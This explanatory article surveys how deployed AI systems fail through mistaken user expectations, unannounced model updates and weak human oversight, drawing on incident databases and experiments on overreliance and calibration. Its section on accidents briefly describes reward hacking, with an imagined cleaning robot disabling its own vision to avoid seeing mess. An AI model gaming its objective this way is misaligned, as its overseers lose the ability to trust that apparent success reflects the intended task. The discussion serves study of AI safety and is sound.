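# Mistaken expectations, careless updates and weak human oversight in deployed AI systems

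## What are these three failures, and why are they studied together?

A deployed AI system is a trained model in real use, together with the interface, settings, instructions, users and operators around it. Hospitals, police forces, benefit offices and software companies run such systems, and inspecting the model alone does not reveal some of the ways they fail. Three of these failures recur. In an expectation mismatch, people believe a system can do more, or less, than it can. In a harmful update, a developer replaces or retrains a model that people already use, and something that used to work stops working, which engineers call a regression. In a failure of human oversight, a person is responsible for watching a system and correcting or stopping it, but lacks the knowledge, time or means to do so.

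### How a model becomes a product

Developers build most current models by training them. A program makes predictions on a large set of examples, measures how far its predictions are from the right answers, and adjusts the model's many internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The developer then tests the model on examples held back from training. The figures in a technical specification, such as the percentage of correct answers and the number of false alarms, come from this test.

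Users interact with a model's weights through a product layer, which includes the standing instructions sent with every question to a chatbot, the default settings, the rules for what the system keeps from earlier conversations, and the cut-off above which a score triggers an alert. An update can change the weights, through retraining, or the product layer, as when an engineer rewrites the instructions or moves a cut-off. Users may notice just as large a difference after the second kind of update, even though the weights stay the same.

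Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, illustrates how much the product layer can affect results. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used it at the default setting to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95 or 99 per cent. But *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that the company had promoted the service with thresholds of 80 or 85 per cent, and that the advice to raise them was in manuals that users did not read.

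### One case with all three failures

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads the vital signs of patients arriving in the emergency department and scores their risk of collapsing within a day. The tool is specified to flag at least 85 per cent of the adults who later collapse. The sales team promises more, and nurses begin to rely on the scores for children too, although the training records included no children.

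Some months later the developer retrains the model on newer records. Out of every 1,000 adults who collapse, the old version flagged 860 and the new one flags 890. The new version flags 70 patients whom the old one missed, but it misses 40 whom the old one flagged, most of them elderly people with an infection and no fever. The nurses had learned to rely on the tool to catch such patients, and nobody tells them about the change.

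Then an old man comes in, grey and confused, and the tool gives him a low score. The nurse on duty, who is the tool's official supervisor, disagrees with the score but can't change it on the screen. The queue follows the scores, and the doctor who could overrule them is operating, so the man waits.

The model meets its specification throughout, but the specification did not cover children, or which patients make up the 85 per cent, or what a nurse can do at the screen.

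This case is invented, but something similar happened in aviation. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes how angry pilots were after one of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Nobody had told them that the aircraft had new software, or that it would override their commands in some rare but dangerous situations, and their manual did not mention it. The software was not a trained model, so the same pattern can occur without machine learning. Machine learning creates more opportunities for it, however, because data and model versions change all the time, as MITRE also notes.

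### Accidents and the designer's intent

AI safety research has often started from the designer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an accident as a case where a designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system designed and deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

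The designer may have written down the wrong objective. A cleaning robot rewarded only for speed may knock over a vase (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision (reward hacking). The designer may instead know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, as when the robot would have to ask staff about every object it throws away (scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, the learning can go wrong. The robot may try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or bring habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

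This scheme covers part of what happened in the emergency department. Distributional shift describes the children's cases well enough. But the developer intended a certain flag rate for adults and got it, while the managers, the nurse and the patient expected other things, and a definition based on the designer's intent gives their expectations no weight. Arguably, any designer of a hospital tool also intends patients to be safe, and Amodei and colleagues do list implementation errors among the causes of accidents. But none of their five problems would lead an investigator to the sales talk, the unannounced update or the nurse's screen. They also judged that systems which only give people recommendations have relatively limited potential for harm, but that depends heavily on people being able to reject a bad recommendation.

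In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases that fit three of the scheme's five problems and asked what had gone wrong. For safe exploration, they chose the fatal crashes of an Uber test vehicle and a Tesla on Autopilot. On their reading, US accident investigators gave more weight to safety culture and to how the drivers interacted with safety features than to the software's failure to recognise an obstacle. For scalable oversight, they examined IBM's Watson for oncology, which learned from guidelines and journal articles instead of patient records.

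Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that exposed subscribers' viewing records and led to a lawsuit. It is an odd fit, since the harm came from the release of data, not from a model's behavior. They use it to argue that those who control a system can knowingly set its priorities against other people's interests. In that case, the gap between intent and outcome that the 2016 definition requires may not exist.

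They conclude from the cases that mistakes in engineering practice (specification, validation, integration, maintenance) deserve attention alongside flaws in the formal objective. They also conclude that researchers should check their list of safety problems against real events, and that people other than the designer should have a say in what counts as safe.

A workshop paper of a few pages can show that some accidents match the 2016 descriptions but have reported causes that those descriptions leave out. A single well-investigated crash would be enough for that. The paper cannot show how common such accidents are, because it uses cases picked to fit its headings and leaves out reward hacking and distributional shift. It also cannot show that the human causes outweigh the technical ones, which would require comparing similar models under strong and weak safeguards. Four incidents are too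 few to support its closing claim that reports hardly ever trace such cases to a technological malfunction. An accident can also have both kinds of cause. A car that recognised the pedestrian in time might well have stopped for her, however lax the company behind it was.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had terms for the human side long before this exchange. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguish four ways people deal with automation.

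*Use* means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

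Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

Later research on AI has kept the distinction and defined one side of it more precisely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that overreliance is commonly defined as adopting an output that is wrong or delegating a task to a system that should not have it. This definition concerns conduct, so a nurse who distrusts the tool but follows its wrong score because she is busy has overrelied on it.

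Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse, in many cases, to false alarms, which they attribute to designers ignoring the base rate, or how rare the condition is. If 10 of every 1,000 arriving patients are about to collapse, a tool that flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. A nurse who learns from experience to ignore these alarms is responding sensibly, but she will ignore the real ones too.

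According to Parasuraman and Riley, abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's misuse or disuse of a system can result from decisions made far above her. The hospital that made a nurse responsible for scores she could not change is a clear example. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for safety-critical engineering work, still cites the four categories to support the rule that a record of human acceptance does not establish that the accepted result is correct. The categories do not account for updates, which can turn proper use into misuse overnight without any change in what the operator does.

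### Two classifications of AI failure

Raji and colleagues tagged each of 283 incidents, most of them reported in the press, with the element or cause of failure. The tags fell into four groups. The first is impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face. Engineering failures include bad design, bad implementation and missing safety features. One example they give of missing safety features is the appeals process for Idaho's disability benefits formula, where the reviewers thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question a result. Post-deployment failures appear when conditions or users differ from what the developers planned for. Communication failures are false or misleading claims about what a product does.

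*Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) lists 11 challenges, arranged by the stage of care at which they arise. The research team observed a falls-prevention programme for older people in England for over 100 hours and held 53 interviews there. They then reviewed 22 long-running studies of other tools and held five workshops in which 15 practitioners helped sort the results. The list includes problems that an incident database would rarely capture. In one hospital, clinicians rarely saw the patient histories that a tool produced because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. In the falls programme, staff treated the factors that weighed most in a prediction as a guide to which service a person needed, although nobody could act on those factors.

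The table places the three failures in each scheme. The matches are approximate, since neither scheme had this division in view.

| Failure | Raji and colleagues | Reinmund and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation mismatch | Overstated or misrepresented capabilities; unanticipated interactions | Limited understanding; insufficient causal information; mismatched objectives |
| Harmful update | No class; robustness issues come nearest | No class; data inconsistencies come nearest |
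| Failed oversight | Missing safety features | Decision point disconnect; value conflicts, in part |

The middle row is probably empty because of the methods used. An incident report usually describes one version of a system at the time of the harm, and Reinmund and colleagues follow a tool that is already deployed and making predictions. Their closest example to an update is a hospital that changed the sensitivity of its troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, while it was introducing a warning system. The new readings no longer matched the scale the model had learned. This is the reverse of an update, because the surroundings changed and the model did not, but the people who work with the model have to make the same adjustment.

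The three failures are studied together because each can occur while the model meets its technical specification. An average test score doesn't show what users believe about the model, which previously correct answers are now wrong, or whether the supervisor has a working way to intervene. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly notes that faults may appear only in real use, or take a different form there, so even an informative evaluation of the model is not enough. The failures also contribute to one another. An update makes what users have learned about the tool's weak spots out of date, and a supervisor who relies on outdated knowledge of them will check the wrong cases.

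### Does "sociotechnical" excuse a bad model?

Scholars call failures of this kind sociotechnical, meaning that they arise from a combination of people, organisations and technology. A serious objection is that if every failure has roots in culture, training and workflow, the vendor of a poor product can always blame the customer. New York's transit authority ran a facial recognition pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per cent and went ahead with the programme anyway; staff training would not have fixed the system. Raji and colleagues argue that a product that does not work does not belong on the market, so there is no need to weigh its costs and benefits. They looked for the product's own part in each failure and set aside failures of infrastructure or environment that did harm through it.

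A wider view can add responsible parties without excusing any. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. Raji and colleagues hold that designers can prevent such misuse with instructions, warnings or error messages, and that a system without them does not function properly. Reinmund and colleagues, by contrast, write that existing accounts blame either designers who understand too little about social life or technology too rigid to fit it, and that both kinds of account overlook what users do with a tool once they have it.

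The reply holds only if investigators still ask whether the model was good enough for the task, and report its error rate alongside their account of the workplace. They can then consider how changing either one alone would have affected the outcome. A doctor would have seen the old man in the emergency department if a better model had given him a high score, or if a nurse had been able to move him up the queue. Because either the developer or the hospital could have prevented the harm, neither can cite the other as an excuse.

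## How often do they appear in records of AI incidents?

No one has a reliable rate for any of the three failures. The closest available figure comes from a public archive of AI accidents, where overreliance accounts for about one incident in nine. That figure combines mistaken expectations with weak oversight and leaves out harmful updates, which have no category in the archive.

### How an event becomes a record

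The AI Incident Database is a non-profit archive that opened to the public in November 2020. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), its founder, Sean McGregor, modelled it on aviation and hoped that engineers, risk officers and product managers would learn from past mistakes. US law requires the aviation industry to report incidents, as the database's *Initial Collection Methodology* points out, but the AI Incident Database depends on what is already public. Anyone can submit a report, usually an article from the news or trade press, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Reports of the same event go into one record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put the total at over 750 incidents, drawn from more than 3,000 reports. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later gave a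 figure of more than 1,200, with 279 added since the start of 2025.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) recently expanded the written rules that the editors follow. A source must identify a specific event, an AI system and a harm or near miss. The editor must also judge that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the system.

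These rules limit what researchers can count. If a lawyer files a brief with citations that a chatbot invented, that is an incident, but if she spots them in her draft, there is normally no record. The database therefore cannot show how often human checking works. The causal test also tends to exclude cases of underreliance. For example, a patient who collapses after a nurse dismisses a correct alarm would also have collapsed without the tool.

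The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor with far less human involvement. A news-tracking service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly have followed) and unrelated news. The document gives the daily number of incidents and hazards as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. Another model uses three articles on each event to record the type of harm, its severity, the country and the people affected.

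The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to end up as separate events. This limit suits breaking news but is a poor fit for studying causes, because investigators may need months to find out what went wrong.

### A count of overreliance

In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering 2015 to 2025. They gave each incident's title and description to three language models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) with identical instructions, and counted it as overreliance only if all three agreed. They counted 147 such incidents, or 11 per cent. They report that the number has grown as AI has spread, and that overreliance has made up a sustained share of all reported incidents over the decade.

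One of the team then coded 100 of the incidents by hand without seeing the models' votes, and agreed with the models on 78. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.53. Ibrahim and colleagues call this moderate and consider it good enough to describe a trend, but not to compare categories or test for a change at a particular date.

The description of the check also conflicts with its published table. According to the description, the models had labelled 50 of the 100 incidents as overreliance, but the table fits a sample with only 37. If the table is right, the human coder found overreliance in 26 of those 37 incidents and in 11 of the 63 that the models had rejected. At the same rates, the whole database would contain roughly 310 cases, or 23 per cent, about twice the published count. One coder and a doubtful sample aren't enough to establish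 that figure, but it shows how much the total could change when the coder and the models agree only moderately.

The instructions also defined overreliance broadly, to include users who "blindly followed AI recommendations", harm from a lack of human supervision, and the use of AI as sole decision-maker where human judgment was needed. Mistaken expectations and failed oversight therefore received the same label. It would apply to two lawyers whose court filing contained six invented citations, whether they thought the chatbot had looked up real cases or knew that it might invent some and did not check. Better information might have helped if they had thought the cases were real, but if they knew the risk, they needed time to check or a rule that someone must.

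Rereading the incident records would not always reveal what the user believed, because editors keep each description to about 500 characters and leave out speculation about motives.

Ibrahim and colleagues concede that documented harm from language models' wrong answers often consists of isolated cases. They attribute this partly to the lack of valid ways to measure overreliance, and argue that developers should not wait for better evidence before acting. The lack of measurement is a good reason to start measuring, but the problem could turn out to be either small or large.

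### What organisations did afterwards

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines responses to incidents using a larger collection of 9,705 media articles from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. The language model GPT-5-mini extracted the actions mentioned in each article, and found at least one in 6,893 articles, or 71 per cent.

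The model then gave each article up to five labels from a list of 32. Researchers at MIT had devised 23 of the labels by sorting the measures recommended in 13 framework documents. These include testing and auditing, staged deployment (releasing a system step by step) and monitoring. Popchanovska and colleagues added nine for actions that fit none of these, such as restricting a system, training people, investigating the incident, paying compensation and denying responsibility. The added nine account for 9,629 of the 23,994 labels that the model assigned, or 40 per cent.

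Published guidance and actual responses seem to differ. Testing and auditing was the most common heading in the 13 documents, with 127 measures, while monitoring after release had 50. Two-fifths of the labels for actual responses fell under headings missing from the original list. But part of the gap depends on how the team defined its categories. MIT's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* gives "capability restriction mechanisms" as an example under an existing heading, which is close to the new category for restricting a system. Other new labels cover lawsuits and fines, which courts and regulators impose on an organisation.

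The response to an incident is also poor evidence of its cause. Air Canada suspended its chatbot after an incident that cost the airline US$482 in refund liabilities. Suspension would have stopped further harm whether the model was weak, customers expected too much of it, or nobody was checking its answers. Training is just as ambiguous, and the category includes victim counselling and public media literacy as well as staff instruction. Even knowing training's exact share would not show how often untrained operators had caused the harm.

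Answering the title's question about what works would take a different kind of evidence. The model extracted nine actions from one article on disturbing videos in the YouTube Kids app, among them an apology and the company's statement that it acts quickly when it discovers inappropriate content. So a promise counts as a measure whether or not it had any effect. To check the labels, Popchanovska and colleagues read 300 of the classified texts and revised the model's instructions until they were satisfied. They also found that different instructions changed each category's share by only 1 to 3 per cent. The labels are therefore stable, but they could still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake under every wording. Because they counted articles, an event with heavy press coverage can appear many times.

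### Why harmful updates are missing

The core fields of the AI Incident Database and the fields the OECD lists for its monitor do not include one for recording a model update as the cause of harm. An editor of the database enters the developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems involved, and describes the rest in a paragraph. Atherton and McGregor's guide lists updating a model as an example of a response to an incident, under the heading of correction. Some harmful updates may well be in the records under other descriptions, but users cannot find them by filtering on a field.

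Reporters would struggle to supply the information anyway, because people outside the company usually see only one version. In the invented hospital from the previous section, a local newspaper could discover that an AI tool had given a sick old man a low score. Someone would have to run his data through both versions to learn that the earlier one would have flagged him, and perhaps only the developer still has it. Product names make the change harder to see. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as the one with that name in 2026.

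The entry rules screen out many of the remaining cases. Editors normally reject reports of degraded performance that had no meaningful consequences, and aggregate claims that can't be traced to identifiable events. Yet the harm from an update is often hard to trace to particular events. At the hospital, when the new version missed a patient whom the old one would have flagged, it looked like an ordinary miss, and the developer's overall figures had improved. The postmortems that some companies publish are a better source on this kind of failure than any incident count.

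### Why the counts are not rates

The AI Incident Database has no total for how often people use AI systems, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of incidents per use. Aviation safety can be measured per mile travelled, and the database cites an 81-fold fall in air deaths since 1970 on that basis. If reports of overreliance on AI doubled while use grew tenfold, the rate per use would fall by 80 per cent, but a chart of yearly counts would show only the doubling.

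Reporting these failures as a share of all incidents avoids the need for the missing total, but the share depends on everything else in the database. Ibrahim and colleagues told their models not to count deepfake scams as overreliance, so a surge in such scams would lower overreliance's share even if people relied on AI exactly as before. The mix of incidents does change. TIME reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving human interaction with computers rose. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* likewise divides coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain relative attention while others lose it.

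Changes in the rules also make it harder to compare years. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of submissions that did not meet the criteria for an incident, and editors now file such submissions separately as "issues". The database opened in late 2020, so contributors must have gathered many of its earlier cases retrospectively. The OECD changed its method in November 2024. Its previous method, described in *Event Registry data*, included a sentiment score based on the first five sentences of an article. Staff are now reclassifying the older events with language models, which should make the series more consistent but may change past totals.

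Greater use of language models to classify incidents brings its own errors. The AI Incident Database has also developed a classification tool, mainly to cope with a growing volume of reports, according to its *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. Mistakes can accumulate when one model works on material that another has selected, as GPT-5-mini did with articles from the OECD monitor. Agreement between models does not guarantee accuracy either, because similar models may misread a description in similar ways, and two of the three that labelled overreliance came from OpenAI.

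Press coverage may distort the records most. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and stories in English to be overrepresented, and harm inside private organisations or in routine administration to be underrepresented. Some failures are therefore probably more likely to be recorded than others. Invented citations are easy to discover because court filings are often public and judges sometimes fine the lawyers responsible. A benefits clerk who approves wrong scores because she has two minutes for each file may never come to a reporter's attention, even if she harms far more people.

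## Why do people misjudge what an AI system can do?

Incident records seldom show what a user believed about a system, but experiments can. Experiments suggest that people judge AI systems much as they judge one another. People infer general ability from a few answers, take a fluent explanation as a sign of knowledge, and expect a system to be reliable at tasks they find easy themselves. These habits work less well with a model, whose strengths and weaknesses can combine in ways that would be odd in a person. People can also trust a good system too little and abandon it after seeing it fail.

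### Inferring ability from a few answers

Someone who watches a colleague solve a physics problem will reasonably assume that she can also do arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such inferences the human generalization function. It describes how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief about whether the model would answer another correctly.

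The rule matters because users choose what to ask. An ordinary test fixes the questions in advance, so a model that can do everything another can, and more, never scores lower, but in real use it may. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user works out A's limits and asks it 20 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. She decides that B is good at mathematics in general and asks it 20 questions on each of the three subjects. B gets 40 of the 60 right, or 67 per cent against A's 100. But B has given her 20 more right answers than A did, along with 20 wrong ones, so it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps.

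To measure the rule, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw the model's answer to a different question, and then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects including law, literature and logic. For most random pairs of questions, respondents did not change their estimates, so the team trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs for which they would. The team collected 18,972 examples.

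People generalised fairly predictably. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT could tell which was which about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a formula that used only whether the first answer was right. According to BERT's predictions, people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent of pairs) than after a right one (32 per cent). These generalisations could still be wrong. For example, respondents who saw Meta's Llama-2 70B solve a problem about consumer spending became more confident that it could work out a line of arithmetic, which it got wrong.

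Vafa and colleagues report that stronger models can do worse when mistakes do much more harm than right answers do good. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, a model is worth using only when its chance of being right is above 99 per cent. They scored eight models on how well people's beliefs about each model matched its answers, and gave more weight to misplaced trust as this threshold rose. GPT-4 had the best score at 50 per cent, 0.569, and still led at 90 per cent. At 99 per cent it came last with 0.379, behind the much smaller Alpaca with 0.392.

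That difference is small. At the highest threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trust a model's wrong answers, and the figures imply that people would give a wrong answer from either model a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right. Each score also comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions and uses beliefs that BERT predicted. So the study provides better evidence that people trust wrong answers from weak and strong models about equally than it does that a stronger model is more dangerous.

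Other experiments help explain this trust. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to other people's choices than to the model's, an error the paper calls anthropomorphic projection.

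Even someone without these habits could misjudge a model from a few answers, because a model can respond differently to the same request. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on another run. Someone who saw only one good run would have ranked them among the best.

### Fluent and long answers

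A chatbot user normally has only the text to judge an answer by. The language model also assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and researchers call the probability of the chosen answer the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence with users' own estimates of whether the answer was right.

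They measured two differences, which a small invented example can illustrate. A chatbot answers four questions and gets two right.

| Answer | Correct? | Model's confidence | User's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 98% |
| B | Yes | 60% | 84% |
| C | No | 70% | 92% |
| D | No | 20% | 86% |

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. The model's average confidence is 60 per cent and the user's is 90, while only 50 per cent of the answers are correct. The model is therefore off by 10 points and the user by 40, which makes the *calibration gap* 30 points. (With more data, researchers group answers of similar confidence, work out the error in each group and take a weighted average.)

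Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Here, a right answer can be paired with a wrong one in four ways. The model's confidence is higher for the right answer in three of the four pairs, a score of 0.75. The user's confidence is higher for the right answer in two, a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between the two scores, 0.25.

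Narrowing one gap does not necessarily narrow the other. If the user subtracted 40 points from every estimate, her average would be exactly right, but she still could not tell which answers to reject.

In the first experiment, 122 people without specialist knowledge read explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The participants' discrimination scores were 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants were also much less well calibrated than the models, mainly because they were overconfident.

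A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. Long ones from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and a level of confidence. People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. They did give lower estimates when a reply began with an expression of uncertainty.

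The study's design may explain part of the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Someone whose level of trust suited easier, everyday questions would have looked overconfident in this test. This objection applies less to the discrimination result, which depends on how people rank the answers and not on their overall level of trust.

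Chatbots' explanations are more convincing than they should be. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this is partly because developers train chatbots on human ratings of their replies, and raters tend to prefer longer, more detailed text. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* adds that citations, an orderly structure and an assertive tone make a reply look like an expert wrote it, whether or not it is right. Asking the chatbot how sure it is may not help much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research in which models mostly rated their confidence at between 80 and 100 per cent, however accurate they were.

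Even if both gaps were closed completely, users would still make mistakes, because they could spot errors no better than the model's internal confidence allows. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found discrimination scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In one example, a model with an error rate of 25 per cent could reduce it to 5 per cent only by withholding more than half of its correct answers.

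### When easy tasks are not safe

People also expect a system to manage whatever they would find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models did additions, unscrambled anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and did small office tasks such as putting a list of drugs in alphabetical order. The team rated the difficulty of each item from 0 to 100, using a survey of how often people thought an average person would fail at it.

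People's difficulty ratings were a useful guide on average, since the models made more mistakes on items rated harder. But users still had to check answers at almost every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60 per cent accuracy on even the simplest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, and it was close to perfect on easy items only in science. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail when someone typed "Add 3913 and 92".

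Models also began to fail differently. Early models often produced text that was not an answer, which users could easily notice. Later models nearly always gave a plausible answer, and more of their replies were wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the outputs, they found few areas where people rarely accepted a wrong answer. The exceptions were easy additions and many of the anagrams, which anyone can check. The share of correct answers also rose, so "less reliable" in the paper's title refers to how well users can predict and catch errors.

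These models are now old, and the study left out those that use tools or advanced reasoning methods. Newer models do much better on everyday requests. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested models small enough to run on a user's own machine on chat requests sorted into four levels of difficulty. The 2025 models succeeded on 98 to 99 per cent of requests at the three easier levels and 92.6 per cent at the hardest. Ordinary chat now has something close to the safe zone that Zhou and colleagues could not find, though one failure in 50 or 100 requests still matters to a person who has stopped checking.

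AI models still fail in odd ways outside ordinary chat. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested models that reason step by step before answering. They consistently failed on some counting, logic and travel-planning problems that are easy for people, partly because they took statistical shortcuts or lost track of long texts. The team also rewrote famous puzzles to make the solutions trivial, and the models did not always do better on the easier versions. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 models small tasks of the kind economists use in experiments. The models averaged 100 per cent on addition but were weak at counting zeros, a visual search task that takes people less thought than addition.

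It isn't clear whether models' mistakes are becoming more like ours. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), a classifier distinguished human errors from those of weaker models more easily than from those of stronger ones, which suggests that they are. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) offers evidence against this. It compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday causal reasoning and found broadly similar errors, but two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, matched human responses less closely. They scored 90 and 87 per cent, while the people scored 71 per cent.

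Both results could be true, since one study compared the content of wrong answers on 56 tasks where people and models had all made mistakes, and the other compared which items were hard for each. A strong model may fail on few of the items people find hard, but still give the kind of wrong answer people give when it does fail. Someone deciding what to hand over to a model mostly needs to know where it will fail, and how hard a task is for people may be becoming a poorer guide to that.

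An AI system's consistency also varies with the difficulty of the question. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that larger models in the Qwen3 family answered easy questions more coherently than smaller ones did. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were as erratic as the smaller models' or more so, although that trend was noisy. One good answer to a hard question is therefore weak evidence that the system will answer the next one well.

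### How users respond to errors

If errors on easy tasks surprise people, they might damage trust more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The auction rules gave them an incentive to bid what the chance was worth to them.

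People bid less after more errors, with the average falling from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy tasks (23 cents) and errors on hard tasks (25 cents). The study could only detect differences of about 5 cents or more, so a smaller effect remains possible.

The bids also fell surprisingly little. For someone indifferent to risk, a 90 per cent chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents and a 50 per cent chance is worth 25, a drop of 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. This may be partly because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted that they could do it well. Still, the result suggests that people who see a poor record may adjust too little.

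Anthis and colleagues propose that how much people rely on a tool depends both on whether its failures match their expectations and on how clearly they can see where it fails. A calculator is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it can and can't do. Their experiment made the pattern of errors unusually easy to see, because the diagrams ran in order of difficulty and all the errors fell at one end. A chatbot user meets errors one at a time, on unrelated tasks, and often never learns that an answer was wrong.

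*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies what people do when nobody points out a chatbot's errors. The researchers asked 77 participants from two universities to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip with a GPT-4 chatbot. They planted plausible false information in the chatbot's replies and measured overreliance by how much of it ended up in the finished work. A browser extension logged every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste.

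Participants who relied on the chatbot heavily tended to skip the task instructions at the start, return to its replies repeatedly, and paste in whole sections with little editing. Lighter users read the instructions carefully, worked more independently once they had checked a reply, and edited text after pasting it. Some heavy users did hesitate over a false statement, but they put a follow-up question to the chatbot that had produced it and accepted the answer.

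These are correlations, and the study's design encouraged reliance on the chatbot. Liu and colleagues told participants to use it and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it. The logs cannot show whether a student who pasted a paragraph unread mistakenly trusted it or was responding reasonably to the deadline.

### Trusting a system too little

People can also reject a system that would have helped them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argue in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their example, a driver who picks a slow route herself shrugs it off, but if her satellite navigation picks it, she may not want to use the device again.

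They tested this in five studies with 206 to 1,036 participants each. In the first, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real applicants had gone on to do. Some saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants.

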